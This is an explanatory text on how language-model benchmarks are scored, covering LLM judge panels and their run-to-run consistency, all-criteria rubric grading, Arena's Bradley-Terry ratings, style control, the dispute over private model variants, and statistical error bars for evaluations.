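To reduce self-preference, evaluators use panels of judges from different companies. Artificial Analysis has panels of three, usually with one model each from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google where it names them, but it combines their verdicts in different ways. Suppose two judges would pass a response and one would fail it:

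- On MLCR-AA, a science test, the majority decides, and the response passes.
- On Harvey LAB-AA, a legal test, the task's score is the share of judges who passed every criterion. The response gets two-thirds, provided it contains no material hallucination.
- On AA-Briefcase, only one judge from the panel grades each check, so the result depends on which judge that is. The same judge grades a given check for every model, which keeps the comparison fair on that check.

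The AA-Briefcase method costs no more than using a single judge and spreads each judge's preferences across the benchmark. None of the three methods reduces a bias that all the judges share, such as a preference for length.

### One judge, ten runs

Swapping the order and controlling for length deal with consistent biases. Ayyagari's September 2026 study measured how much a judge's verdicts change at random. Evaluators usually try to prevent this by fixing the judge's model version and setting its temperature to zero. Ayyagari did both with four judges on Google's cloud platform. Ten candidate models answered each request once, and each judge then graded the same saved responses ten times, so any change between runs came from the judging.

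Ten runs make 45 pairs, and the flip rate of a comparison is the share of those pairs in which the verdicts differ. If a judge picks one response seven times and the other three times, 7 × 3 = 21 pairs differ, and the flip rate is 47%. The table shows the average flip rate over all comparisons for Arena-Hard and AlpacaEval 2. MT-Bench uses ratings instead of comparisons, so its column shows how often the lead between two models on a question changed from one run to another.

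| Judge | Arena-Hard | AlpacaEval 2 | MT-Bench (first turn) | Mean MT-Bench rating |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.13% | 0.24% | 0.74% | 7.90 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 3.57% | Incomplete | 14.71% | 7.64 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 4.94% | 5.29% | 5.39% | 9.58 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 5.16% | 9.71% | 12.15% | 8.33 |

Flip rates ranged from 0.13% to about 5% on Arena-Hard and reached almost 10% on AlpacaEval 2. The flips were concentrated in a minority of comparisons. Gemini 2.5 Pro, the study's principal judge, gave the same verdict in every run on 87.5% of the Arena-Hard comparisons. On the other 12.5%, two runs disagreed about 40% of the time.

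These changes mostly averaged out in Gemini's rankings. On both comparison benchmarks, it ranked the same model first and the same models in the top three and top five in every run, and no model beat the baseline in one run and lost to it in another. Lower in the AlpacaEval ranking, two Llama models with win rates of 39.6% and 39.3% swapped places in 4 of the 10 runs. The Sonnet judges' rankings varied more. On Arena-Hard, Sonnet 4.5 always ranked the same model first, but its top three differed in more than half of the pairs of runs.

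A rough calculation shows why the changes matter so little to an average. If a model wins half of its 500 Arena-Hard comparisons, the standard error of its win rate (the typical size of the random error in an average) is about 2.2 percentage points. Replacing a judge that has Gemini's flip rate with one that never changes its verdict would reduce this only to about 2.1. Most of the uncertainty comes from having only 500 requests, since a different 500 would have suited some models better and others worse.

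Ayyagari tested this by simulating new sets of requests from the existing ones. The ten ranked models form nine neighbouring pairs, and a pair counted as unresolved if the higher-ranked model stayed ahead in fewer than 95% of the simulations. With Gemini as the judge, six pairs were unresolved on Arena-Hard and four on AlpacaEval 2. Removing the judge's run-to-run variation did not change these counts, and for the other judges it resolved at most one more pair. The counts depend on how close the ten models are, so they would differ for another leaderboard. For these models, Ayyagari concludes that an Arena-Hard gap of less than 3 points does not support a claim that one model is better.

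Changing the judge had a larger effect than rerunning the same one. On Arena-Hard, Gemini and Sonnet 4.5 ordered about 8 of the 45 pairs of models differently, while Gemini and Sonnet 4.6 differed on about 13. Ayyagari also listed 15 results one might expect, such as a newer model beating an older one. Twelve held in every Gemini run, but only eight held in every run of every judge. On MT-Bench, the mean rating differed by almost two points out of ten between judges, so a rating means little unless the reader knows which judge gave it.

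One disagreement looks like self-preference. Gemini was the only judge that ranked Gemini 2.5 Pro above Qwen3-235B on Arena-Hard, and all three Claude judges ranked Qwen3-235B higher. But Ayyagari had capped responses at 2,048 tokens, which cut off about 13% of those on Arena-Hard. Judges may differ in how they treat unfinished responses, and the study can't separate that effect from self-preference.

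It has other limits. The cloud platform may have returned some stored verdicts instead of running the judge again, which would make a judge look steadier than it is. If this happened more often for Haiku, it could explain part of Haiku's low flip rate. Gemini ran with the smallest reasoning allowance available, and a larger one might have changed its results. The baseline's response always came first, so a steady preference for one position would have shifted win rates without causing flips. Ayyagari measured only consistency, so the results don't show whether the verdicts were correct.

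### ListQA: many small verdicts

In *ListQA*, Kulkarni and Vaideeswaran (2026) found much smaller changes when they repeated the grading for their benchmark. Its 9,045 questions ask for lists of three to ten facts, such as a singer's award-nominated songs. A program splits each response into elements and pairs each element with the most similar one in the reference list. The judge, an open model called GPT-OSS-120B, then marks each pair separately as correct or incorrect.

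The score for each question is an F1, which combines precision (the share of the response's elements that are correct) and recall (the share of the reference list that the response covers). In one example, a model had to list the four Academy Awards won by *All Quiet on the Western Front*. It named all four and added one that the film did not win, so its precision was 4/5, its recall was 4/4, and its F1 was 0.89.

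Kulkarni and Vaideeswaran used a language model as a judge to grade the responses of three models five times each. They set the judge's temperature to 0.7, which should make its verdicts less repeatable than at zero. The largest difference between runs was 0.0017 on a scale from 0 to 1, or 0.17 percentage points.

Between 10% and 14% of the questions received different scores across the five runs, which is close to the 12.5% of Arena-Hard comparisons on which Gemini's verdict changed across ten runs. But each change has less effect on ListQA's average. ListQA has 18 times as many questions as Arena-Hard, which by itself makes the random error about four times smaller. Partial credit reduces it further, because grading one element of a list differently moves the question's score by a fraction of a point, while reversing a comparison turns a full win into a loss.

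The type of question may also help. Deciding whether "NE Patriots" matches "New England Patriots" requires less judgment than choosing between two essays with no reference answer. Neither study varied the form of grading while keeping the judge and the questions the same, so the size of this effect is unknown.

Here too, changing the judge affected the score more than repeating the run. Kulkarni and Vaideeswaran regraded Claude Opus 4.6 with three smaller judges from the Qwen family, and its score ranged from 34.5% to 36.2%. That 1.7-point range is about ten times the largest difference between repeated runs. It is also wider than the gap between Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Opus 4.7, which scored 34.6% and 35.0% with the usual judge, so a table that mixed judges could put the two models in the wrong order.

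Repeatable grades can still be slightly off, and running the judge again would not reveal the error. Human graders checked 3,313 list elements and agreed with the judge on 92.8% of them. The judge was stricter overall, scoring each of the three models in that check 1.4 to 2.8 points lower than the human graders did.

### GDP.pdf: one task set, two procedures

Rubric grading raises the same questions about the judge, and two organisations answer them differently for the benchmark GDP.pdf. The data company Surge AI created its 100 tasks, each of which asks a model to answer a professional's question about a long document such as a lease or an insurance policy. Experts wrote the rubrics, which have 1,275 yes-or-no criteria in total. The paper *GDP.pdf* (Garre, Ritchie and colleagues, 2026) describes how Surge AI runs the benchmark. Artificial Analysis runs the same tasks differently.

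| | Surge AI | Artificial Analysis |
|---|---|---|
| How the model receives the document | The original PDF, through the document feature of the model's provider | Extracted text of every page, plus page images if the model accepts them |
| Judge | Gemini 3.5 Flash | GPT-5.6 Luna (medium) |

Both organisations run each task five times. In both versions, the judge grades one criterion at a time, without access to the PDF. This works because each criterion states exactly what the response should or should not contain. One task asks for the first five companies to offer paid bereavement leave, and a footnote in the document removes Mastercard from the list. The judge can check whether a response includes Mastercard without reading the footnote. However, the judge cannot catch an invented fact that no criterion covers. *GDP.xlsx* (Garre, Mehta and Chen, 2026), which describes a related benchmark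 about spreadsheets, uses a judge that can open the file.

Surge AI deliberately tests the model together with the provider's PDF-processing software, because customers who upload a PDF use both. Artificial Analysis avoids that software because outsiders can't see how it works and a provider can change it without changing the model. But when a document has too many pages for a model's limits, Artificial Analysis shrinks or combines the page images, and sometimes sends only the text, which omits much of the content of a floor plan.

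Artificial Analysis says its scores and Surge AI's are not directly comparable. If a model scores higher in one version, the cause could be the document or the judge. Grading one set of saved responses with both judges would isolate the judge's effect.

### All criteria or nothing

The two organisations do share a strict rule for the headline score. An attempt passes only if it meets every criterion in the rubric, with no partial credit, and the score is the share of attempts that pass. Garre and colleagues want the benchmark to show what a model can be relied on to get right.

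The all-pass rule makes scores much lower than the share of criteria met. Suppose a task has ten criteria and a model has a 95% chance of meeting each one, independently of the others. Its chance of meeting all ten is 0.95 to the tenth power, or about 60%. The same model would score 95% if the score were the average share of criteria met.

| Chance of meeting each criterion | 5 criteria | 10 criteria | 20 criteria |
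|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 59% | 35% | 12% |
| 95% | 77% | 60% | 36% |
| 99% | 95% | 90% | 82% |

The number of criteria therefore affects the score. An expert who splits one requirement into three may make a task harder to pass without changing what it requires.

Real criteria are rarely independent. A model that reads the wrong row of a table may fail several at once, which raises the all-pass rate for a given average. With ten criteria per task and a 95% average, the all-pass rate would be 95% if the model always met all ten or failed all ten, and 50% if it never failed more than one criterion per task. Nobody can calculate either measure from the other without the individual grades, so both organisations also use the average share of criteria met as a secondary measure.

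In July 2026, the best model on Surge AI's version, GPT-5.6 Sol, passed 30.7% of attempts. The rubrics have about 13 criteria on average. If every rubric had 13 and the criteria were independent, a model could get this score by meeting each criterion about 91% of the time. The true rate is probably lower, because failures tend to cluster in the same attempts.

The judge's mistakes compound in the same way. Suppose a judge wrongly fails 1% of the criteria that a response meets. A perfect response to a ten-criterion task would pass about 90% of the time, while its average share of criteria met would fall by one percentage point. Wrongly passing a criterion has less effect, because it changes the result only if the response also passes all the others.

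## From 2023: ratings computed from votes

On Arena, people rather than a judge model compare responses. LMSYS, a group of university researchers, launched the site as Chatbot Arena in May 2023. The site later became a company called LMArena, which then shortened its name to Arena. The company reports more than 10 million monthly users and 82 million votes.

### One vote

In Arena's battle mode, a user enters a prompt and sees responses from two unnamed models. The user picks the better response or declares a tie, and the site then reveals the models' names. According to Arena's *FAQ*, only votes cast before the user sees the names affect the ratings. Users can also choose two models by name and compare them, but those votes don't count toward the ratings.

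Arena then filters the votes. Arena's *Leaderboard Changelog* describes three main filters:

- Repeated prompts. Arena keeps only a limited number of votes on the most frequent prompts, which removes about 10% of all votes.
- Identity leaks. A language model flags conversations in which the user tries to find out which model is answering. It flags fewer than 4% of votes.
- Unusual voters. Since September 2025, Arena has dropped votes from users whose choices look arbitrary.

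If the packing-list vote passes, it becomes one row of data that records the left model, the right model and the winner. Arena gives less weight to common kinds of battles so that the models it shows most do not dominate the result.

### From votes to ratings

A plain win rate would favour models that happened to meet weak opponents. Arena instead fits a Bradley-Terry model, which gives each model one rating, R, and predicts the result of a battle from the difference between two ratings:

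P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + 10^((R_B − R_A) / 400))

If A leads by 100 points, the exponent is −0.25. Ten to the power of −0.25 is 0.56, and 1/1.56 is 0.64, so the model predicts that A wins 64% of the time.

| Lead in points | Predicted wins |
|---|---|
| 0 | 50% |
| 20 | 53% |
| 50 | 57% |
| 100 | 64% |
| 200 | 76% |
| 400 | 91% |

The constants 400 and 10 put the ratings on the same scale as chess ratings. *Chatbot Arena and the Elo rating system* (bryanyzhu, 2024) reproduces code from an Arena notebook that also starts every model at 1,000. The starting value doesn't affect predictions, which depend only on the differences between ratings. Some descriptions of the method, including Arena's own, use the number e in place of 10 and then multiply by 400. Taken literally, that would mean a model with a 100-point lead would win only 56% of the time.

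A computer finds the ratings by searching for the values that make the recorded votes most probable. With only two models, if model A wins 64 of 100 battles against model B, the best-fitting ratings are 100 points apart. A tie counts as half a win and half a loss, so 50 wins, 28 ties and 22 losses give the same gap.

With more models, one set of ratings has to fit every pair. If A beats B 64% of the time and B beats C 64% of the time, A ends up 200 points above C. The formula then predicts that A would beat C in 76% of battles, even if there are no votes comparing the two directly. This prediction can be wrong, because a single number cannot represent a model whose strengths and weaknesses matter more against some opponents than others.

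The site originally used the Elo system from chess, which updates two players' ratings after every game. These ratings depend on the order of the games, which makes sense for people who improve. LMSYS's *Chatbot Arena* (2023) explains that the site moved to Bradley-Terry in December 2023 because most models do not change and the site had the full record of battles.

The new method assumes that a name always refers to the same model. LMSYS had been combining votes for two versions of GPT-4. When it separated them, the March 2023 version scored 1201 and the June version scored 1152, a gap that predicts the older version would win 57% of the time against the newer one. LMSYS could not tell at first whether users really preferred the older version or whether the gap came from changes in the voters and opponents.

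### A test that changes every day

A fixed benchmark gives every model the same items, while Arena uses whatever prompts its users type. *Chatbot Arena* (2024), the paper that introduced the method, presents these user prompts as a strength because they are fresh and reflect real use.

But it also means that models from different periods were tested on different prompts. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) found that the share of prompts in languages other than English rose from 23.9% in April 2023 to 43.5% in January 2025. Russian alone rose from 1% to 15.7% between April 2023 and December 2024. A model that writes good Russian would have gained from this change only if Arena had not already retired it from battles.

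Arena's own decisions change the mix too. In March 2026, it began turning 10% of its ordinary one-model chats into battles, and in May it started counting the votes from them. These battles include earlier conversation, and their prompts tend to be longer, harder and more focused on coding.

The prompts also reflect who uses the site. Singh and colleagues cite an analysis of 33,000 Arena conversations in which dozens of questions mentioned *Star Trek* and none mentioned Chaucer. A company choosing a model for insurance claims may learn little from an overall rating based on such questions. Arena publishes separate ratings for several occupations and for the 5.5% of prompts that are expert-level.

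### Style control

Voters, like judge models, can be swayed by length and layout. In 2024, Li, Angelopoulos and Chiang, in *Disentangling style and substance in Chatbot Arena*, added style to the Bradley-Terry fit. In the ordinary fit, only the two ratings affect the predicted result. With style control, the prediction also includes a term for each style feature:

predicted lead = (R_left − R_right) + length term + layout terms

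The predicted lead replaces the rating difference in the win-probability formula. The computer estimates the ratings and the size of each style term together from the same votes. It can separate the two because a model's response is sometimes longer than its opponent's and sometimes shorter.

The first version used four features: length in tokens, and the numbers of headers, bold passages and lists. Each feature is the difference between the two responses' counts divided by the sum of those counts. A gap of 20 tokens therefore gives a length difference of 0.02 when the responses have 520 and 500 tokens, but 0.33 when they have 40 and 20.

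Suppose the left packing list has 500 tokens and the right one 300, a difference of 0.25, and the fit finds that such a difference is worth 30 points. Two equally rated models would then have a predicted result of 54% to 46% in favour of the longer response. If the left model wins exactly 54% of battles like this one, the length term explains its advantage and its rating does not rise. (The 30 points are hypothetical.)

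Length mattered far more than layout. LMArena's *Does Sentiment Matter Too?* reports a later fit in which the coefficient was 0.238 for length and 0.029 for headers. When Li, Angelopoulos and Chiang first applied the controls, GPT-4o-mini and Grok-2-mini fell below most of the leading models, while Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama 3.1 405B rose.

They acknowledge that the votes cannot show why longer responses win, so the length term, like AlpacaEval's adjustment, may also penalise useful detail.

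Arena used the same technique in May 2026 for the battles that interrupt ordinary chats, adding a term for each of two biases. Voters favoured the response on the left, and they favoured models from the company whose model had written the earlier part of the conversation.

Readers need to check which fit a table uses. In August 2025, for instance, Arena set its search leaderboard to the ordinary fit because style affected search votes differently.

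### Intervals and ranks

A different set of votes would produce slightly different ratings, so Arena publishes a 95% confidence interval with each rating. It used to compute these intervals by resampling the votes many times and refitting the ratings each time. Since July 2025 it has used a formula that gives almost the same result with much less computing.

LMArena's *Arena-Rank*, which introduces the site's open-source ranking code, includes an example based on votes released that month. Gemini 2.5 Pro has a rating of 1124.1 with a variance of 10.85. The standard error is the square root of the variance, 3.3 points, and the interval extends 1.96 standard errors on each side of the rating, from 1117.6 to 1130.5. An earlier preview of the model has a much wider interval, from 1082.0 to 1113.8.

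Arena derives two kinds of rank from these figures. The raw rank is the model's position when the ratings are in order, with no ties. The rank spread runs from the best to the worst position that the intervals allow:

- Best rank = 1 + the number of other models whose lower limit is above this model's upper limit.
- Worst rank = 1 + the number of other models whose upper limit is above this model's lower limit.

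Here are three hypothetical models:

| Model | Rating | Interval | Raw rank | Rank spread |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| X | 1500 | 1492 to 1508 | 1 | 1 to 2 |
| Y | 1490 | 1480 to 1500 | 2 | 1 to 3 |
| Z | 1478 | 1468 to 1488 | 3 | 2 to 3 |

No model's lower limit is above Y's upper limit of 1500, so Y's best rank is 1. Both other models have upper limits above Y's lower limit of 1480, so Y's worst rank is 3. Only Y's upper limit is above X's lower limit of 1492, so X's worst rank is 2. Only X's lower limit is above Z's upper limit of 1488, so Z's best rank is 2.

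Arena considers two models tied if their rank spreads overlap. By that rule X and Z are tied, since both could be second. But their intervals don't overlap, and the votes clearly favour X. The ratings and intervals are more useful than the ranks for comparing two particular models.

### Private variants

In April 2025, Singh and colleagues challenged the fairness of the leaderboard. Several of them worked at Cohere, a company that develops models and submits them to Arena. They examined records of 243 models and about 2 million battles, and found that some developers tested many versions of a model under code names before release. Only the version a developer chose to release had to appear on the leaderboard.

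To count these private variants, they ran 5,864 battles between January and March 2025 and asked the anonymous models who they were. They attributed 27 variants to Meta before it released Llama 4, and ten to Google. These attributions are approximate because a model can be wrong about who made it. But private testing was certainly common. LMArena's *Celebrating Community Impact* reports more than 300 pre-release tests alongside more than 400 public models.

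Publishing only the best variant biases the rating upward even if the voters are honest and the software works correctly. A measured rating is the model's true rating plus a random error, and a developer who picks the highest of several measurements tends to pick one with a positive error. Singh and colleagues prove that the expected maximum of several independent measurements is higher than the expected value of a single one, unless the measurements have no random error.

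The bias grows with the measurement error and the number of variants. Suppose a developer submits identical copies of one model, each measured with a standard error of 10 points. If the errors follow a bell curve, the top score among two copies will be about 6 points too high on average, among ten about 15, and among 27 about 20.

Singh and colleagues also simulated variants that differ from each other. In their summary of findings, choosing the best of ten variants gains about 100 points, but in their description of the simulation, choosing the best of twenty gains about 50. The two figures can't both come from the same simulation, because choosing from more variants can't reduce the expected gain.

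They then tried it on the real site. Two identical copies of their model Aya-Vision-8B scored 1052 and 1069, with four other models between them. Two different versions of a larger model scored 1059 and 1097, with nine between them.

### Arena's reply

Arena answered that the two identical copies had overlapping confidence intervals, so their scores were within the expected noise. This is correct, because each interval extended about 20 points on either side and a 17-point difference could easily arise by chance. Singh and colleagues already knew that the difference was due to chance, because the models were the same. They objected that a developer could publish the score of 1069 and discard the 1052.

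Arena also disputed the size of the gain. It pointed out that the original simulation drew scores from bell curves whose arbitrary spread determined the result. Singh and colleagues' current text describes simulated battles and a Bradley-Terry fit, so the 50-point figure may come from a revision. Arena's own simulation, which started from real votes, gave a bias of about 11 points after 50 tests with 3,000 votes.

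A rough calculation supports a figure of that size. After 3,000 votes against evenly matched opponents, a rating has a standard error of about 6 points, so the highest-rated of 50 identical copies would score about 14 points too high. Ties would make both numbers somewhat smaller.

Much of the remaining disagreement is about what to count as bias. *Feedback on Figure 7*, Arena's technical response, argues that the simulation mixes luck, which fades as new votes arrive, with real differences in quality between variants. Arena considers helping developers find the best variant part of a benchmark's job.

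That is reasonable if the aim is to rate the released model accurately, but it doesn't address a complaint about comparisons between companies. A developer that tries 27 versions on Arena's voters can choose the one they like most, which gives it an advantage over a developer that tries only one. The higher rating would be accurate for these voters but would be weak evidence of which company has the better model for other purposes.

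Arena said that any provider may test as many variants as the site has capacity for, and that large companies test more because they develop more models. It had helped Cohere test nine unreleased models in 2025, two to three times as many as it had for xAI or OpenAI. It also denied that its policy was secret, noting that its rules on unreleased models had been public since March 2024. But in the same reply, Arena promised to state explicitly that providers may test multiple variants, which suggests that the earlier rules were unclear on this point. Singh and colleagues found no private tests by academic laboratories in the period they studied.

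Arena sells evaluations to model developers, so it has a commercial interest in these arrangements. That is a reason to check its figures, but its 11-point estimate holds up fairly well.

### Sampling and retirement

Singh and colleagues also found that Arena showed some models much more often than others. One model from Google and one from OpenAI each appeared in 34% of the sampled battles on their busiest days, while Reka's model never exceeded 3.3%. These peaks come from small samples. OpenAI's peak was 34 of 100 battles, which GPT-4.5 Preview reached the day after the date in its name.

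New models get extra battles so that their ratings settle quickly. The policy LMArena (2025) published in May gave them five times the basic weight until they had 3,000 votes, and gave the top ten models three times the basic weight. Arena said in its reply that it shows the best models more often to improve users' experience.

Reweighting the votes can stop frequent appearances from distorting the ratings, but a developer whose models appear more often still collects more prompts. Singh and colleagues tested how useful such data could be by training three copies of a model on different data mixtures. The copy trained without Arena data won 23.5% of comparisons against Llama 3.1 8B on the Arena-Hard prompts, and the one trained on 70% Arena data won 49.9%. These two copies scored almost the same on MMLU, at 66.5% and 65.9%.

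Arena objected that Arena-Hard involves no human votes. The experiment therefore shows that the data help with Arena-style prompts, but it doesn't measure how many points a developer would gain on Arena itself.

The last major finding by Singh and colleagues was that 205 of the 243 models had almost stopped appearing in battles, which they called silent deprecation. Arena listed only 47 models as retired. The two groups must overlap, because together they come to more than 243. Retirement affected 80% of proprietary models and almost 90% of open ones.

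A retired model keeps its old results while the prompts change. Singh and colleagues simulated four models on two kinds of task, with the second kind becoming more common over time. Model B beat model D 90% of the time on the first kind but only 20% on the second. When D left halfway through, it missed the battles that suited it, and the final order of all four models changed. Because the simulation used extreme differences, it shows that the problem can occur but not how large it is on the real leaderboard. Reweighting the votes can't remove the problem, because D has none on the later tasks.

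### Llama 4 Maverick

Arena's defence of private testing depends on the highly rated model being the one people can use. In April 2025, however, the Llama 4 Maverick model on the leaderboard was Llama-4-Maverick-03-26-Experimental, which was different from the version Meta had released for download.

In a statement reproduced in Willison (2025), Arena said Meta should have made it clearer that this was "a customized model to optimize for human preference", and that Meta's interpretation of the policy did not match what Arena expected. Arena published more than 2,000 of the model's battles, added the downloadable version to the site and announced a change to its rules.

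More votes would not have corrected this rating, because the experimental model did appeal to voters. Its manner was part of the appeal, since the model dropped in rank when LMArena controlled for style, emotional tone and emoji. It stayed in the data after the dispute. In the *Arena-Rank* example, which has no style control, it ranks ninth, with a rating of 1067. Readers of that table can tell which version was rated by the word "experimental" in its name.

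### The policy in 2026

Arena has since rewritten its rules. The version dated 30 April 2026 is titled *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation*. A later, undated version, *Live and Community-Driven AI Model Evaluation*, keeps most of the April text and limits the leaderboard to models available worldwide from their original developers.

A model can enter the leaderboard if people can download it or use it through a public service or programming interface. Arena can also list a model shortly before its release if the developer publicly promises to release it within two weeks and confirms in writing that the release will be identical to the tested model. If the two differ, Arena removes the model until it can retest it.

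A public model needs at least 1,000 votes before it appears on the leaderboard. Once testing begins, the developer cannot stop it, and Arena publishes the score. A developer can withdraw an unreleased model at any time. Arena sends the developer the results privately and removes the model from the site. If the developer later releases a model that it tested anonymously, Arena marks the score as preliminary until the model has enough new votes.

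These rules adopt some of the changes that Singh and colleagues proposed:

| Proposal | Arena's rule in 2026 |
|---|---|
| Publish the score of every variant tested | Results for unreleased models stay private |
| Set a public limit on variants, such as three at a time | Several variants allowed, with no stated limit beyond the system's constraints |
| Retire equal shares of open and proprietary models | No quotas; Arena may retire models that are unavailable, outdated, or worse and more expensive than others |
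| Choose battles that reduce uncertainty fastest | Usually equal chances for public models, with adjustments, and reweighted votes |
| List every retired model | Public list of models retired from battle mode |

The matching rule directly addresses the Llama 4 case, and the public list addresses silent retirement. The preliminary label addresses the luck in choosing the best variant, but less precisely than the May 2025 rule, which required 2,000 new votes after release if a developer had tested more than ten variants at once. The label applies however many variants the developer tested, but Arena does not say how many new votes are enough.

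It also does not say whether votes cast before the release still count toward the rating. For example, a rating might be 11 points too high after 3,000 votes. Another 3,000 would roughly halve the error if Arena kept the old votes, and remove it if Arena excluded them. Arena can exclude old votes, as it did in July 2026 when it recalculated Claude Fable 5's scores on four leaderboards using only votes from 1 July onward.

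The lower minimum makes lucky results more likely. In May 2025, a model normally needed 3,000 votes, unless its interval was narrow enough to separate it from its neighbours. With 1,000 votes, the standard error is about 11 points instead of 6, and the best of 27 identical variants would first appear with a score about 22 points too high. Such a score carries a preliminary label, but the policy does not require Arena or the developer to publish how many variants were tested.

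## From 2024: error bars and what they cover

Arena helped make confidence intervals familiar, but in 2024 most question-and-answer benchmarks still published an average with no error bar. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) showed how to calculate one. Miller, who works at Anthropic, used standard statistical formulas that other sciences have used for decades.

### Two sources of chance

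Miller treats the items in a benchmark as a random sample from a much larger, imaginary population of similar items. The writers of a 198-question science test could have written a different 198 questions, and a model would probably have scored a little higher or lower on those. The model's average score over the whole population is the skill the test is meant to measure.

Luck in the responses matters too. A model might answer a certain question correctly in 70% of attempts, but a single attempt records either 1 or 0. Miller therefore splits the variance of a score (the square of its standard error) into two parts:

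variance of the score = (variance from the choice of items + variance from random responses) / number of items

The first part is large if some items are much harder for the model than others. The second is large if the model often gets an item right in one attempt and wrong in the next.

With one attempt per item, the evaluator doesn't need to separate them. If each grade is 1 or 0 and the model's average on n items is p, the standard error is √(p(1 − p)/n). For a score of 75% on 198 items, this is √(0.75 × 0.25 / 198) = 0.031, or 3.1 percentage points. The 95% confidence interval (1.96 standard errors on each side) runs from about 69% to 81%.

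| Items | Standard error at a score of 75% | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 6.1 points | ±12.0 |
| 198 (GPQA Diamond) | 3.1 | ±6.0 |
| 500 (SWE-bench Verified) | 1.9 | ±3.8 |
| 14,042 (MMLU) | 0.4 | ±0.7 |

Halving the standard error takes four times as many items.

The larger population is an assumption that doesn't suit every test. *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (Wang, 2025) gives the example of important open problems. If the aim is to solve those particular problems, only the randomness of the responses matters. Most benchmarks are more like a science test, where few people care about the particular questions, so the error bar also has to include the variation from the choice of questions.

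### Repeats

An evaluator can reduce the second part of the variance by giving the model each item several times and averaging the grades. The average estimates pass@1, the expected share of items solved in a single attempt.

Miller works through a case in which the model's chance of success varies evenly from 0% to 100% across the items. The variance from the choice of items is then 1/12, and the variance from random responses is 1/6. With K repeats the second figure becomes 1/(6K), and the first stays the same. The total is (1 + 2/K)/3 times what it would be with a single attempt. On a 198-item test this gives:

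| Repeats | Variance compared with one attempt | Standard error |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100% | 3.6 points |
| 2 | 67% | 2.9 |
| 4 | 50% | 2.5 |
| 16 | 38% | 2.2 |
| Unlimited | 33% | 2.1 |

Most of the benefit comes from the first few repeats. Even unlimited repeats would leave a standard error of 2.1 points, because repeats only measure more precisely how the model does on these 198 items. Reducing the standard error to 1 point would take more than 800 items.

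A common mistake is to treat every response as a separate item. Sixteen repeats of 198 items make 3,168 responses, and applying the simple formula to all of them would give a standard error of 0.9 points instead of 2.2.

*Beyond the Singular* (Zhang, Cai and Chen, 2025) measured the effect on real models by collecting 50 responses to every question. For Llama 3.1 8B on MuSR, a reasoning test with 756 questions, the standard error was 1.65 points with one response per question and 1.00 with 50.

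In their data, the best and worst single runs on MMLU-Pro, which has 12,187 questions, differed by 1.3 points for Qwen 2.5 7B and by 1.5 for Ministral 8B. Random variation in the responses would alone produce gaps of about that size. The gap for Llama 3.1 8B was 10.0 points, roughly ten times too large for random variation to explain, so something probably went wrong in at least one run. These formulas assume that each response is independent of the others, and they don't allow for a fault that affects a whole run.

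Separating the two sources of chance also helps explain the 10-point gap between Anthropic's GPQA Diamond score for Claude 3.5 Sonnet and the average of Epoch AI's 16 runs. Both groups used the same questions, so the choice of questions can't explain the gap. If Anthropic ran the test once, random variation in the model's responses would give the gap a standard error of about 3.6 points, even if every question were as unpredictable as possible for the model. The gap is nearly three times that, which supports Epoch AI's view that the settings differed.

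### Temperature zero

At a temperature of zero, the model picks the most probable token at every step. Miller advises against using this setting as a shortcut for removing randomness, unless the evaluator wants to know how the model behaves at that temperature.

On a true-or-false test, the model's chance of success at its normal temperature might again vary evenly across items from 0% to 100%. At temperature zero, the model always gives its more probable answer, so an item with a 70% chance of success becomes a certain success and one with a 40% chance becomes a certain failure. The expected score is still 50%, and the standard error of a single run is unchanged. But all of the variance now comes from the choice of items, so repeats can't reduce it. At the normal temperature, enough repeats would have cut the variance to a third.

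Changing the temperature can also change the score. If a model's chances of success vary evenly across questions from 33% to 100%, its expected score is 67% at the normal temperature and 75% at zero. Zhang and colleagues found that Llama 3.1 8B scored 24.8% on MuSR at temperature zero and averaged 29.0% over 50 responses at a temperature of 0.7. On MMLU-Pro, Ministral 8B's score fell from 39.7% at zero to 36.3% at 0.7.

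Runs also differ at temperature zero, which matters most for agents, because their early choices affect everything that follows. In *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026) ran SWE-bench Verified ten times for each combination of three open models, two scaffolds and two temperature settings. Within each combination, the best and worst runs were 2.2 to 6.0 points apart. At temperature zero, one model's scores still ranged from 19.8% to 25.2%.

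One pair of these runs was identical for the first 93 tokens, and then one continued "Let me search" and the other "Let me check". The first run searched a single file and put its change in the wrong place. The second searched the whole directory, found the right place and solved the task.

Bjarnason and colleagues estimate that an evaluator typically needs 9 runs of each agent for an 80% chance of detecting a 2-point improvement, and 36 runs for a 1-point improvement. These figures treat the 500 tasks as fixed. That many runs are enough to show that an agent is better at these tasks, but more runs can't show that it would do better on 500 different tasks.

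Repeats can also produce scores that measure different things. One model in the study had a pass@1 of 34.4%. It solved 52.9% of the tasks at least once in five attempts (pass@5) and 15.5% in all five (pass^5). The model and scaffold were the same for all three figures, so a score from several attempts is hard to interpret unless the publisher names the measure.

### Items that belong together

The simple formula assumes that each item is a separate draw from the population. But many benchmarks have groups of related items, called clusters. DROP, the reading test that Hugging Face removed from its leaderboard, has 9,622 questions about only 588 passages. A model that misreads a passage may get most of the questions about that passage wrong.

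For every pair of items in the same cluster, Miller's correction multiplies the differences between each item's grade and the overall average. The product is positive if both grades are above average or both are below it, so the variance increases when items in a cluster succeed or fail together. If grades within a cluster are unrelated, the products cancel out and the correction is close to zero. If the items always succeed or fail together, each cluster counts as a single observation.

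| Benchmark | Source of the clusters | Simple standard error | Clustered standard error |
|---|---|---|---|
| DROP | Questions about the same passage | 0.44 | 1.34 |
| MGSM | The same problem in several languages | 0.86 | 1.62 |
| RACE-H | Questions about the same passage | 0.46 | 0.51 |

These figures come from real Anthropic models. On DROP, the correct standard error is three times the simple one, so the 9,622 questions give about as much information as 1,000 unrelated ones. The difference is small on RACE-H, another reading test, which shows that sharing a passage doesn't always affect the standard error much. An evaluator therefore has to calculate the correction from the item-level data.

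### Comparing two models

Leaderboard readers usually want to know whether one model is better than another. The simplest method combines the two models' standard errors by squaring them, adding the squares and taking the square root. This ignores that both models answered the same items.

Suppose model A gets 150 of 200 items right and model B gets 140, a gap of 5 percentage points. Their standard errors are 3.1 and 3.2 points, which gives a standard error of 4.5 points for the gap. The 95% interval for the gap runs from −3.7 to 13.7 points, so B could easily be as good as A.

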